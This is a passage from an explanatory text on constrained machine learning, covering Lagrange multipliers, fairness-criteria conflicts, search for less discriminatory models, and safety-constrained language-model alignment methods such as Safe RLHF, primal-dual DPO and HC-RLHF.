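A limit on averages can leave some residents with a safety score of 1, as in the earlier coin toss. Limits on individual cases are stricter, and Chamon and Ribeiro handle them by giving each training example its own multiplier. They trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without limits, changing a person's recorded gender changed the prediction in about 8% of test cases. With a limit on each case, it did so in less than 1%. The multipliers were largest where the limit was hardest to meet. People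 who were non-white, born outside the US or married were overrepresented among the fifth with the largest multipliers.

Chamon and colleagues tested limits on group averages with COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. An ordinary classifier predicted reoffending for 52.2% of African-Americans and 24.1% of Caucasians. They then required each group's predicted rate to be at most one percentage point above the overall rate. On test data, the rate for African-Americans was about 1.5 points above the overall rate, slightly over the limit, and the rate for Caucasians rose to 39.8%. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the original classifier more often missed Caucasians who went on to reoffend, while the new one more often missed African-Americans who did. Having similar predicted rates across groups is only one of several things people mean by fairness.

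### Does the final model meet the limits?

The error bound above applies to the best achievable loss. As Chamon and colleagues note, it doesn't guarantee that the model from the last round meets the limits. They do prove that if a model is drawn at random from all the rounds, its expected losses come close to meeting them. In the monitor example, the draw would pick A three times in four. They report that the last model was usually good enough in their experiments.

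In the earlier bound, the *M*ν part remains however large the sample is, because the class of models is fixed. Removing it requires a class rich enough to close the duality gap, but such a class is too large to learn from a finite sample. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, address this problem with kernel models, which predict by adding up weighted similarities between a new input and stored examples. They cap the size of these models and raise the cap slowly with the sample size, for instance in proportion to its fourth root.

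They prove that the estimate of the best achievable loss then converges to the true value, with no leftover error. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. No single input has a positive probability.
2. The losses are bounded and don't jump.
3. The kernel models can approximate a very large class of functions, including those that divide the inputs freely.
4. Slater's condition holds.

The amount of data needed depends on the distribution the data come from, and there is provably no single sample size that is enough for every distribution, even without limits. Under a further assumption about how easily models of moderate size approach the best loss, halving the error takes roughly 16 times as much data.

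The guarantee for the returned model is weaker. It needs a fifth assumption, that models trained on the sample approach the best models for the whole population as the multipliers settle. Even then, the model may break a limit by up to an amount that Rahimi and colleagues call the closure–realisation gap. In the monitor example, the gap arises because A and C tie at λ = 1. The multiplier is right, but it only implies that a suitable mix has an average safety score of 3, and neither monitor scores 3 by itself. In the example with 10*x* − *x*², each multiplier has only one best *x*, and the gap is zero.

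The paper also constructs a problem with a gap of 1/4, in which the learner can return a model that breaks the limit by the full 1/4 no matter how much data it has. For problems with ties, the researchers have no general test of whether the fifth assumption holds. The theorems cover kernel models, so they don't directly apply to language models.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the multiplier method to language models. In ordinary RLHF, annotators may struggle to pick the better answer when a user asks how to commit a crime and one answer gives details while the other refuses. In Safe RLHF, annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

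Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of judgements, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model.

The rankings depend only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave them unchanged. The safety labels are therefore needed to set the limit at zero, with harmful answers above it and safe ones below. Under the training formula, a cost of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator would call the answer harmful, and a cost of 2 means 88%.

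Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to enforce in training, so they required the average cost plus a constant *d* to be at most zero. A higher *d* makes the limit stricter. With *d* = 0, three answers with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 9 together just meet the limit, although the last one is very harmful. During training, the language model maximises reward minus λ times cost, and λ rises or falls with the average cost.

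The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that gave both safe and harmful answers, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still made the current model give harmful answers. They called the final model Beaver-v3.

| Measure | Change from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|
| Answers that people labelled harmful | 53.08% to 2.45% |
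| Helpfulness, judged by people | +364 Elo points |
| Harmlessness, judged by people | +238 Elo points |
| Helpfulness, judged by GPT-4 | +245 Elo points |
| Harmlessness, judged by GPT-4 | +268 Elo points |

On the usual scale of Elo, a rating system from chess, a lead of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 points about 80%. The result is good evidence that one model can become both more helpful and less harmful. However, Alpaca-7B was an easy model to improve, and the tests covered only single questions, not longer conversations. Dai and colleagues prove no theorem about the model their training produces.

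### Moving multipliers and fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also compared their method with training on reward minus a fixed weight times cost. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Low weights led to more helpful but less safe responses, and high weights did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still did worse than the moving multiplier.

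One possible reason is that none of the seven weights was close enough to the right one. In the example with 10*x* − *x*², the right weight is 4, and fixing it there gives *x* = 3 at once, which scores 21. A weight of 2 gives *x* = 4, which breaks the limit, and a weight of 5 gives *x* = 2.5, which scores only 18.75. If that explains the result, the main advantage of a moving multiplier is that the developer doesn't have to search for the right weight.

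The other possibility is that the best weight changes during training. When Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its inputs, the multiplier rose above 200 early on and ended between 0 and 0.5. The classifier was more accurate on unaltered images than one trained only on altered images, though training took two to five times as many passes through the data. They suggest that the limit steers the model towards a good region early on and is hardly needed afterwards, which no fixed weight would reproduce. The Safe RLHF comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

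Another fixed penalty applies only when the limit is broken and gives no reward for slack. In the numerical example, the learner would maximise 10*x* − *x*² − *w* × max(0, *x* − 3). Any *w* of 4 or more gives exactly *x* = 3, so a rough upper estimate of the required *w* is enough. This kind of penalty can even overcome the duality gap. If the care service maximises privacy − *w* × max(0, 3 − safety), the totals are 9 − 2*w* for A, 4 for B, 1 for C and 3 for D, and B wins whenever *w* is above 2.5. C's extra safety no longer adds to its total. The drawback is that the slope changes suddenly at the limit, which can make gradient search zigzag, as it does under the Chebyshev rule.

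### Training two models instead of three

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model, which takes a lot of memory. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce this to two models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO works because the best policy under a KL penalty reveals the rewards behind it. For two answers, the difference in reward is

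β × [ln(π₁/ρ₁) − ln(π₂/ρ₂)],

where π₁ and π₂ are the policy's probabilities for the answers and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reference model's. In the earlier RLHF example with β = 1, where the best policy gave the two answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the formula returns a difference of 1, which matches the rewards of 1 and 0.

Du and colleagues first train a model this way on helpfulness comparisons. Suppose the first answer also has a cost of 1, the second has a cost of 0, and the multiplier is 2. Reward minus twice the cost is then −1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, so the best policy gives the first a probability of 0.27. The formula returns 1 for the helpful model and −1 for this policy. Subtracting the second value from the first gives 2, and dividing by the multiplier gives 1, the difference in cost. The method therefore trains the second model, without a separate cost model,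 so that the cost differences implied by its probabilities fit people's harmlessness comparisons.

In the full algorithm, people judge whether samples of the new model's answers are safe, the multiplier moves accordingly, and the second model trains again. Du and colleagues prove that a policy drawn at random from *K* rounds nearly matches the best feasible policy on the objective and nearly meets the limit. Part of the error shrinks like 1/√*K*, and the rest depends on how accurately people's judgements measure the costs and how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, a known upper bound on the multiplier, and human choices that follow the standard preference formula. One error term grows with the number of possible prompts times the number of possible answers. This product is so large for a language model that the theorem guarantees little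 about training on a realistic amount of data.

In most of their experiments, Du and colleagues fixed the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4, because repeatedly asking people for judgements is expensive. They also tested a moving multiplier, starting from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and using a published Safe RLHF cost model in place of people. This took less than an hour of extra training and clearly improved the results.

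On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, both versions did better than all the other methods tested. On the Safe RLHF test set, both did worse than Beaver-v3. The first-round Safe RLHF reward and cost models scored the responses in these tests, which may favour Beaver-v3 because it descends from a model trained to score well on them.

### Updates that settle down

Developers release one model, usually the last, so guarantees about averages or random draws are of limited use to them. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) address this problem in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They point out that when the model and the multiplier are both updated in small steps, the two can circle the solution without reaching it.

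The simplest case has two numbers, *x* and *y*. The learner changes *x* to raise the product *xy*, and the multiplier's update changes *y* to lower it. The solution is (0,0). With a step of 0.5, the ordinary updates are

new *x* = *x* + 0.5*y* and new *y* = *y* − 0.5*x*.

The first three points after (1, 0) are (1, −0.5), (0.75, −1) and (0.25, −1.375). The distance from the solution grows by about 12% at each step and reaches 3.05 after ten steps.

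An optimistic update replaces the current gradient with a forecast of the next one, equal to twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This works because the forecast accounts for the gradient's change in direction. From the same start, the points are (1, −0.5), (0.5, −1), (−0.25, −1) and (−0.75, −0.5), and after ten steps the distance is only 0.24.

Li and colleagues prove that with optimistic updates to both the policy and the multipliers, the last policy converges to the best feasible one, and that the bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. This theorem assumes that the search can choose any policy, that rewards are bounded, that Slater's condition holds, and that the reference model gives every answer at least some minimum probability. For a policy with a limited set of parameters, such as a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up near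 the best one, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update. That result also assumes that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the policy's log-probabilities.

The method was tested on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Only the multiplier's update was optimistic, while the language model trained in the standard way, so the experiment doesn't match the theorem exactly. The step sizes were deliberately large, to make the ordinary method unstable. Under those conditions, the optimistic version met the safety limit with a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. This suggests that the optimistic update makes training less sensitive to a badly chosen step size. The experiment doesn't show whether the optimistic update also produces a better model when the ordinary method is well tuned.

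## What if no design can be shown to meet every limit?

None of the care service's four monitors is acceptable if privacy and safety must each score at least 5. The service knows this because it has a complete table of scores. A machine-learning search has no such table, so when it ends without an acceptable design, the reason may be unclear. There may be no acceptable design, the search may have missed one, or it may have found one but collected too little data to show that the design meets the limits. The first case calls for new limits or new options, the second for a better search, and the third for more data.

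### Limits that contradict each other

The multiplier method behaves in a recognisable way when limits contradict each other. Take the design with a score of 10*x* − *x*² again, and require both *x* ≤ 3 and *x* ≥ 4. With a step of 1, the rounds are:

| Round | Multiplier for *x* ≤ 3 | Multiplier for *x* ≥ 4 | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
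| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |

From round 3 on, *x* stays at 3.5, which breaks each limit by 0.5, and both multipliers rise by 0.5 a round forever.

The two violations are *x* − 3 and 4 − *x*. They add up to 1 for every *x*, so at least one is always positive and no design can meet both limits. The same proof works for any set of limits if some fixed, nonnegative weights make the weighted sum of the violations positive for every design.

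This proof isn't always available, even when no single design meets every limit. With floors of 5 and equal weights, a monitor's two shortfalls add up to 10 minus its total score, which is 0 for A and C, 2 for B and 4 for D. The proof needs every total to be positive, and unequal weights make the total negative for either A or C. No single monitor meets both floors, but a fifty-fifty mix of A and C does, because it averages (5,5). Multipliers can prove that limits conflict only when no mix of designs meets them on average.

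In practice, a very large multiplier can mean either that no design meets the limit or that the limit is achievable but strict. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) steer a language model's answers using reward minus a multiplier times cost, without changing the model. They search for the multiplier only up to a cap and assume that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit. If every possible answer had a cost of at least 1 and the limit were 0.5, the search would end at the cap. It would also end there if the limit were achievable but needed a multiplier above the cap.

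### Fairness criteria that can't all hold

The best-known contradiction of this kind concerns fairness. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, proved that several reasonable fairness criteria conflict whenever an outcome is more common in one group than in another.

Suppose the care service uses a model to flag residents who are likely to fall in the next year. It has two groups of 100 residents, with base rates of 50% and 20%, meaning that 50 people in the first group will fall and 20 in the second. The service wants the groups to be equal on three measures:

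- **Precision:** the share of flagged residents who do fall.
- **Miss rate:** the share of residents who fall without a flag, out of all who fall.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of residents with a flag, out of all who don't fall.

If precision is 80% and the miss rate is 20% in both groups, the other numbers follow.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who will fall | 50 | 20 |
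| Of these, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Total flagged, at 80% precision | 50 | 20 |
| False alarms | 10 | 4 |
| Residents who won't fall | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In general, with base rate *b*, precision *p* and miss rate *m*,

false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* × (1 − *m*).

Once *p* and *m* are the same for both groups, only the base rate can differ. The first factor is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so the false-positive rate is four times as high in the first group. Better training can't change this ratio, because it follows from arithmetic.

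The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model is never wrong. The formula also allows a model with a precision of 100% to avoid the conflict, because its false-positive rate is zero in both groups even if it misses a fifth of the falls. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, uses a wider set of measures, including how often people without a flag turn out to have the outcome. The groups still differ on that measure, since 10 of the 60 unflagged residents in the first group would fall (17%), compared with 4 of the 84 in the second (5%). Miconi finds that when base rates differ, only perfect models and trivial ones that flag everybody or nobody avoid the conflict.

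The service could equalise the false-positive rates by making the model worse. If it flagged 12 more people in the second group who won't fall, both groups would have a rate of 20%. Precision in the second group would drop to 50%, and nobody in the first group would be better off.

A common reply is that not every criterion is morally required. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a review of the debate, describes proposals to relax some criteria and arguments for prioritizing some over others. There is a good case for equal precision if a flag only decides where carers spend their time, because a flag should mean the same thing for everyone. But residents who would never have fallen have a stronger complaint about unequal false-positive rates if a flag puts a camera in their bedroom.

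Relaxing the criteria a little can narrow the gap in false-positive rates between the groups. If the service accepts a precision of 84% in the first group and 80% in the second, the first group's false-positive rate falls to 15%, provided a model this accurate exists. The gap is then 10 points instead of 15.

I think the reply is right about the proofs, which show only that the criteria conflict.

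They leave open whether a model that breaks one of the criteria is unfair. A difference in base rates can have an unfair cause. If the first group falls more often because it lives in worse housing, a model with equal precision across groups will reproduce that disadvantage.

### Designs that the search missed

Failing to find a design is weak evidence that none exists. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a controller may be unable to satisfy its constraints because its training was imperfect or because the constraints were badly designed. In their simulation of emergency braking, a policy trained for 50 steps broke the limit, and training for 10,000 steps basically solved the problem.

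More training doesn't help when the constraint covers too few future steps. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle, it won't hit anything in the next second, so it passes a check that covers only that second, but no policy can prevent the crash. The designer has to make the constraint cover more future steps, so that the car brakes while it still has room to stop.

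A single training run can also miss a fairer model. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the data, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate but treat groups differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) gives the example of two models that are both 80% accurate but differ in how much they discriminate.

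The fall model is right about 172 of the 200 residents and flags 50 people in one group and 20 in the other. Another model could flag 40 and 26, with 36 and 18 of those flags correct. It would also be right about 172 residents, but the gap between the groups' flag rates would be 14 points instead of 30.

U.S. discrimination law can hold a firm liable for rejecting a policy that meets its business needs equally well with less disparate impact. In employment, lending and housing, disparate impact usually means a gap between groups in the share of people selected. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) ask when a better model exists and how hard it is to find.

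Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness as its true-positive rate minus a weight times its false-positive rate. With a weight of 1, the fall model scores 56/70 − 14/130 = 0.69. A perfect model would flag only the people who will fall, 50 in the first group and 20 in the second. If it also flagged 30 more people in the second group, both groups would have 50 flags, and the score would be 1 − 30/130 = 0.77. A model with no gap can therefore be more useful than the original. Laufer and colleagues prove that a model with no gap and no loss of usefulness exists whenever the original scores at or below a threshold, which is 0.77 here.

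This weakens the defence that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable, but the proof relies on knowing who will fall, which no real model can predict with certainty. Laufer and colleagues also warn that the alternatives in their proof may not be available or easy to find.

They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, even with full information about the population. A fast general method would also solve the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target, and no fast general method for that is known. But a firm with full information can get as close as it likes to the smallest gap in a reasonable time, so the hardness result is a poor excuse for missing a large improvement.

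Their experiments used two public datasets, one for predicting income (Adult) and one for predicting creditworthiness (German Credit). They trained 10,000 models for each combination of dataset and method, drew up to 100 at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data and tested it on another. On Adult, the gap shrank significantly with every method, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Usefulness rose for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but fell for logistic regression. On German Credit, which is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with, no reduction was significant.

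The model with the smallest gap on the first set of data often did not have the smallest gap on the second. For random forests on Adult, the search picked the model with the smallest gap on the second set only 30–37% of the time. On German Credit, it did so about 1% of the time, as often as picking one of 100 models at random would. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that turns out to be fairer than the one it chose.

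### When to stop searching

A firm can always train one more model, so it needs a rule for stopping. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. It applies to searches that repeat the same randomised training procedure and keep only models that meet the firm's business needs. The firm stops when the amount it expects one more model to reduce the gap is no longer worth the cost of training it.

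The firm can't observe that expected reduction, so the rule uses an upper bound with two factors: the chance that the next model beats the best so far, and the most by which it could do so. After *t* models, with an error allowance of δ, the bound on the chance is

1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)).

With δ = 0.05, this is 7.3% after 101 models and 1.0% after 1,001. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, the next model can reduce it by at most 10 points, so the expected reduction is at most 0.73 points after 101 models and 0.1 points after 1,001.

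The bound is conservative. Before anyone looks at the results, the chance that the last of 102 models is the best is only about 1%. The bound is higher because it must hold with 95% confidence whenever the firm chooses to stop. It also assumes that any better model would have no gap.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage data with three standard kinds of model. The gap often varied by about 20% between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, the true gain from training another was only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The rule generally stopped training tens of models too late, and even later on the mortgage data and for logistic regression.

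Each training dataset had only 3,000 records. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger datasets to vary less, which would leave less to gain from retraining. The guarantee also covers only the procedure that the firm repeats, so even a thousand disappointing models from that procedure can't rule out a fairer model built with different data or a different method.

### Data that can't confirm a design

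A design can look good on the data used to find it and still fail elsewhere. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a lending rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in an old dataset and everyone in a new one. The rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no gap in approval rates between groups on the second, but it is useless for future applicants.

Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, return "No Solution Found" when there isn't enough evidence that a design is acceptable. The user chooses a limit and an error allowance δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a design that breaks the limit must be at most δ.

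Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the idea to Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be helpful while limiting its average cost. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train a candidate model under a stricter limit than the real one.
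3. Estimate the candidate's average cost on the held-out prompts and add a margin for sampling error. Return the candidate if the total is within the real limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

For a limit of zero, the test in step 3 is

mean cost + *t* × standard deviation/√*n* ≤ 0,

where *n* is the number of held-out samples and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. For 95% confidence, *t* is about 1.65. The table uses a mean cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the chance of passing for a model whose true mean cost is −0.10, since the mean in any one sample will vary.

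| Samples | Margin | Mean plus margin | Result | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.166 | 0.066 | No Solution Found | 25% |
| 400 | 0.082 | −0.018 | Model returned | 64% |
| 1,600 | 0.041 | −0.059 | Model returned | 99% |

The estimated cost is the same in every row, so failing with 100 samples means only that 100 samples are too few to tell whether the model is safe.

A model trained to exactly meet the real limit would pass only 5% of the time, so HC-RLHF improves the odds by using the stricter limit in step 2 during training. The margin between the two limits grows with the variation in costs and shrinks as the held-out set gets larger.

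The test has to use fresh data because training favours models that happen to look good on the training prompts. For the same reason, a developer can't keep submitting new candidates until one passes. If 20 models all slightly exceed the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, not the share of returned models that are unsafe. Suppose the procedure runs 1,000 times and tests one candidate each time. If 900 of the candidates are unsafe, and 5% of the unsafe ones and 64% of the 100 safe ones pass, the procedure returns 45 unsafe models and 64 safe ones. Only 4.5% of runs end with an unsafe model, but 41% of the returned models are unsafe.

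The test also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples unless a few extreme costs dominate. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption but requires known bounds on the cost. If costs lie between −3 and 3, a model with a mean cost of −0.10 would need about 5,400 samples to pass, compared with about 275 for the t-test. Both tests assume that users' prompts will resemble the held-out ones.

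### HC-RLHF on three models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained three small language models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. Their cost model rated 97–99% of the HC-RLHF answers as safe. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare HC-RLHF answers with Safe RLHF answers on 100 new prompts.

| Model | Quality judged | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
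| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The reported trend for Qwen2-1.5B is similar. With only 100 prompts, the leads on harmlessness are borderline statistically significant. The gain in helpfulness is surprising because a stricter limit should normally reduce helpfulness, and the experiment doesn't show what caused the gain.

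To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with an error allowance of 10%, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in 30 runs would be only 4%, so the result supports the guarantee. However, every candidate passed the test, so the algorithm never returned "No Solution Found". The experiment therefore shows that the training produced safe candidates, but it provides little evidence about whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

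Another experiment tightened the limit on LLaMA3.2-3B from 0 to −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the limits of −9 and −12. Each setting was run only once.

A cost of zero has a less certain meaning in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point. The statistical test can confirm that the average cost is below zero, but nothing in the training ties zero to what people consider harmful.

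### Sharing an error allowance

HC-RLHF has one limit, but a design often has to meet several, and separate guarantees weaken quickly when combined. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) require every layer of a neural network to reduce the expected error, which gives one limit per layer. If each of *L* limits holds with probability 1 − δ, they put the chance that all of them hold at (1 − δ)^*L*, treating the limits as independent. For 24 layers and δ = 0.05, that is 29%.

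A standard remedy that needs no such assumption is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 5%, a developer can allow 2.5% for each of two limits or 1% for each of five. The price is a larger margin on every test. With 400 samples, a mean cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

| Limits | Allowance for each | Mean plus margin | Result |
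|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −0.018 | Pass |
| 2 | 2.5% | −0.002 | Pass |
| 5 | 1% | 0.017 | Fail |

A developer who tests a single candidate and returns it only if it passes every test doesn't need to split the allowance. Each test can use the full 5%, because a candidate that breaks a limit would be returned only if it passed that limit's test, and the chance of this is at most 5%.

The developer does need to split the allowance when testing several candidates, or when one conclusion depends on several estimates. For example, a second version of the stopping rule by Hays and colleagues estimates from data how large an improvement is likely to be, instead of assuming the worst, and splits its allowance into three parts. On their datasets, the drawback of the wider margins this split produced slightly outweighed the benefit of the better estimate.

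Even without splitting, adding limits makes "No Solution Found" more likely. If a safe model has a 64% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has a 41% chance of passing two tests and an 11% chance of passing five.

### Averages and rare severe harm

Like Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF limits only the average cost, so many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. More held-out data would make the estimate of the average more precise but wouldn't make that answer less harmful.

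Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a method called RAD that compares the whole distribution of costs for a new model's answers with that for a reference model's answers. It sorts each set of costs and compares them rank by rank, from lowest to highest. If the new model's cost is no higher at any rank, its distribution is at least as safe throughout. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

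Full dominance is hard to enforce in training, so RAD uses a weaker requirement. It averages the improvements over all ranks, counting a worse result as zero, and requires this average to reach a set level. The average can therefore reach that level even when the results at some ranks are worse.

| Rank | Reference model's cost | New model's cost | Improvement counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −2 | −4 | 2 |
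| Second | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Highest | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The new model improves by 1.5 on average, so it meets any requirement for average improvement up to that level, even though its worst answer is more harmful than before. Such a requirement encourages dominance but doesn't guarantee it.

Developers can reduce this problem by giving more weight to the worst answers. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does this by counting only a chosen fraction of the answers, the worst ones. If that fraction is a quarter, only the last row counts, the improvement is zero, and the new model fails. A developer might choose this weighting for a medical assistant and a milder one for a general assistant.

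Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings. They measured the share of answers that the cost model rated safe, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

| Weighting | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all ranks | 92% | 38% | 22% | 40% |
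| One rank only | 88% | 40% | 29% | 32% |
| CVaR | 97% | 29% | 47% | 25% |
| Exponentially more weight on high costs | 96% | 28% | 52% | 20% |

Before either method was applied, 55% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF. The other three weightings scored 94–96%. Results for single-rank weighting varied widely between runs.

Exponential weighting looks best overall, because it was safer than Safe RLHF on both tests and about as helpful. CVaR gave safe answers most often and reduced the highest costs, but it was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost. Equal weighting did no better than Safe RLHF on either test, so the benefit seems to come from the extra weight on severe harm and not from comparing whole distributions alone.

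### Relaxing limits at a price

When no design meets every limit, someone has to decide which limits to relax and by how much. Resilient constrained learning, which Ignacio Hounie and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this decision part of training. It gives each limit some slack and adds a penalty that rises faster as the slack grows, such as the square of the slack.

For the care service with floors of 5, the slack a monitor needs is its shortfall on each value.

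| Monitor | Privacy shortfall | Safety shortfall | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 8 |

B has the lowest penalty. Squaring the shortfalls favours several small ones over one large one. A monitor scoring (5,3) misses the floors by the same total as B, but its squared shortfalls add up to 4, which is higher than B's sum.

If the service also has an objective, the result depends on how heavily it penalises shortfalls. Suppose it maximises privacy minus *h* times the sum of the squared shortfalls. A gets 9 − 16*h* and B gets 4 − 2*h*, so B wins only if *h* is above about 0.36. With a lower *h*, the service would choose the help button and accept a safety score of 1.

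The same idea stops multipliers from growing forever. In the example that requires both *x* ≤ 3 and *x* ≥ 4, let the penalty for each slack be twice its square. The best choice is then *x* = 3.8, with slacks of 0.8 and 0.2. Increasing *x* would raise the score at a rate of 2.4 and reduce the second slack's penalty at a rate of 0.8, but increase the first slack's penalty at a rate of 3.2. The gains and losses balance, and the multipliers settle at the two penalty rates, 3.2 and 0.8.

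Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024), in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, apply the method to models that predict many future steps of a series, such as the weather or electricity use. Training on the average error can leave very large errors at some steps, so they limit the error at each step. It is hard to know in advance which limits a model can meet, so the algorithm adjusts them during training. In each round, it updates the model, then increases a limit's slack if its multiplier is above the rate at which the penalty for slack rises, and reduces the slack if the multiplier is below that rate. It then updates the multiplier in the usual way, using the relaxed limit.

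They compared ordinary training with training under fixed and relaxed limits in 288 settings, covering eight kinds of model and nine datasets. They report that the limits made errors more even across the steps while keeping the average error similar. These results use the best of six starting limits in each setting, so a user who tried only one might see less benefit.

A forecaster can usually tolerate a slightly larger error at one step. Other limits are less flexible. If the law requires a safety score of 5, B is illegal with a score of 4, however low its price. The care service would then have to go without a monitor until someone invents one that meets the requirement.

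## How well do these methods work on language models?

A developer who wants a language model to be both helpful and harmless can combine the two values in four ways. The developer can train one model on both rewards at once, or train a separate model for each value and average the models afterwards. The developer can also train a single model to adjust to the balance specified in its prompt, or leave a finished model unchanged and steer its answers as it generates them.

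### Training on several rewards together

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a program or reward model scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage:

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO judges the answers against each other, so it doesn't need the extra network that older methods train to predict rewards.

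The usual practice with several rewards is to add them up for each answer and compute advantages from the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information, for example when a group has two answers and each can earn 0 or 1 on each of two rewards.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
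| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

If two answers earn total rewards of 0 and 1, each total is 0.5 from the mean and the standard deviation is 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the distance from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so their ratio stays the same. Training therefore reinforces an answer that earns both rewards no more strongly than an answer that earns one.

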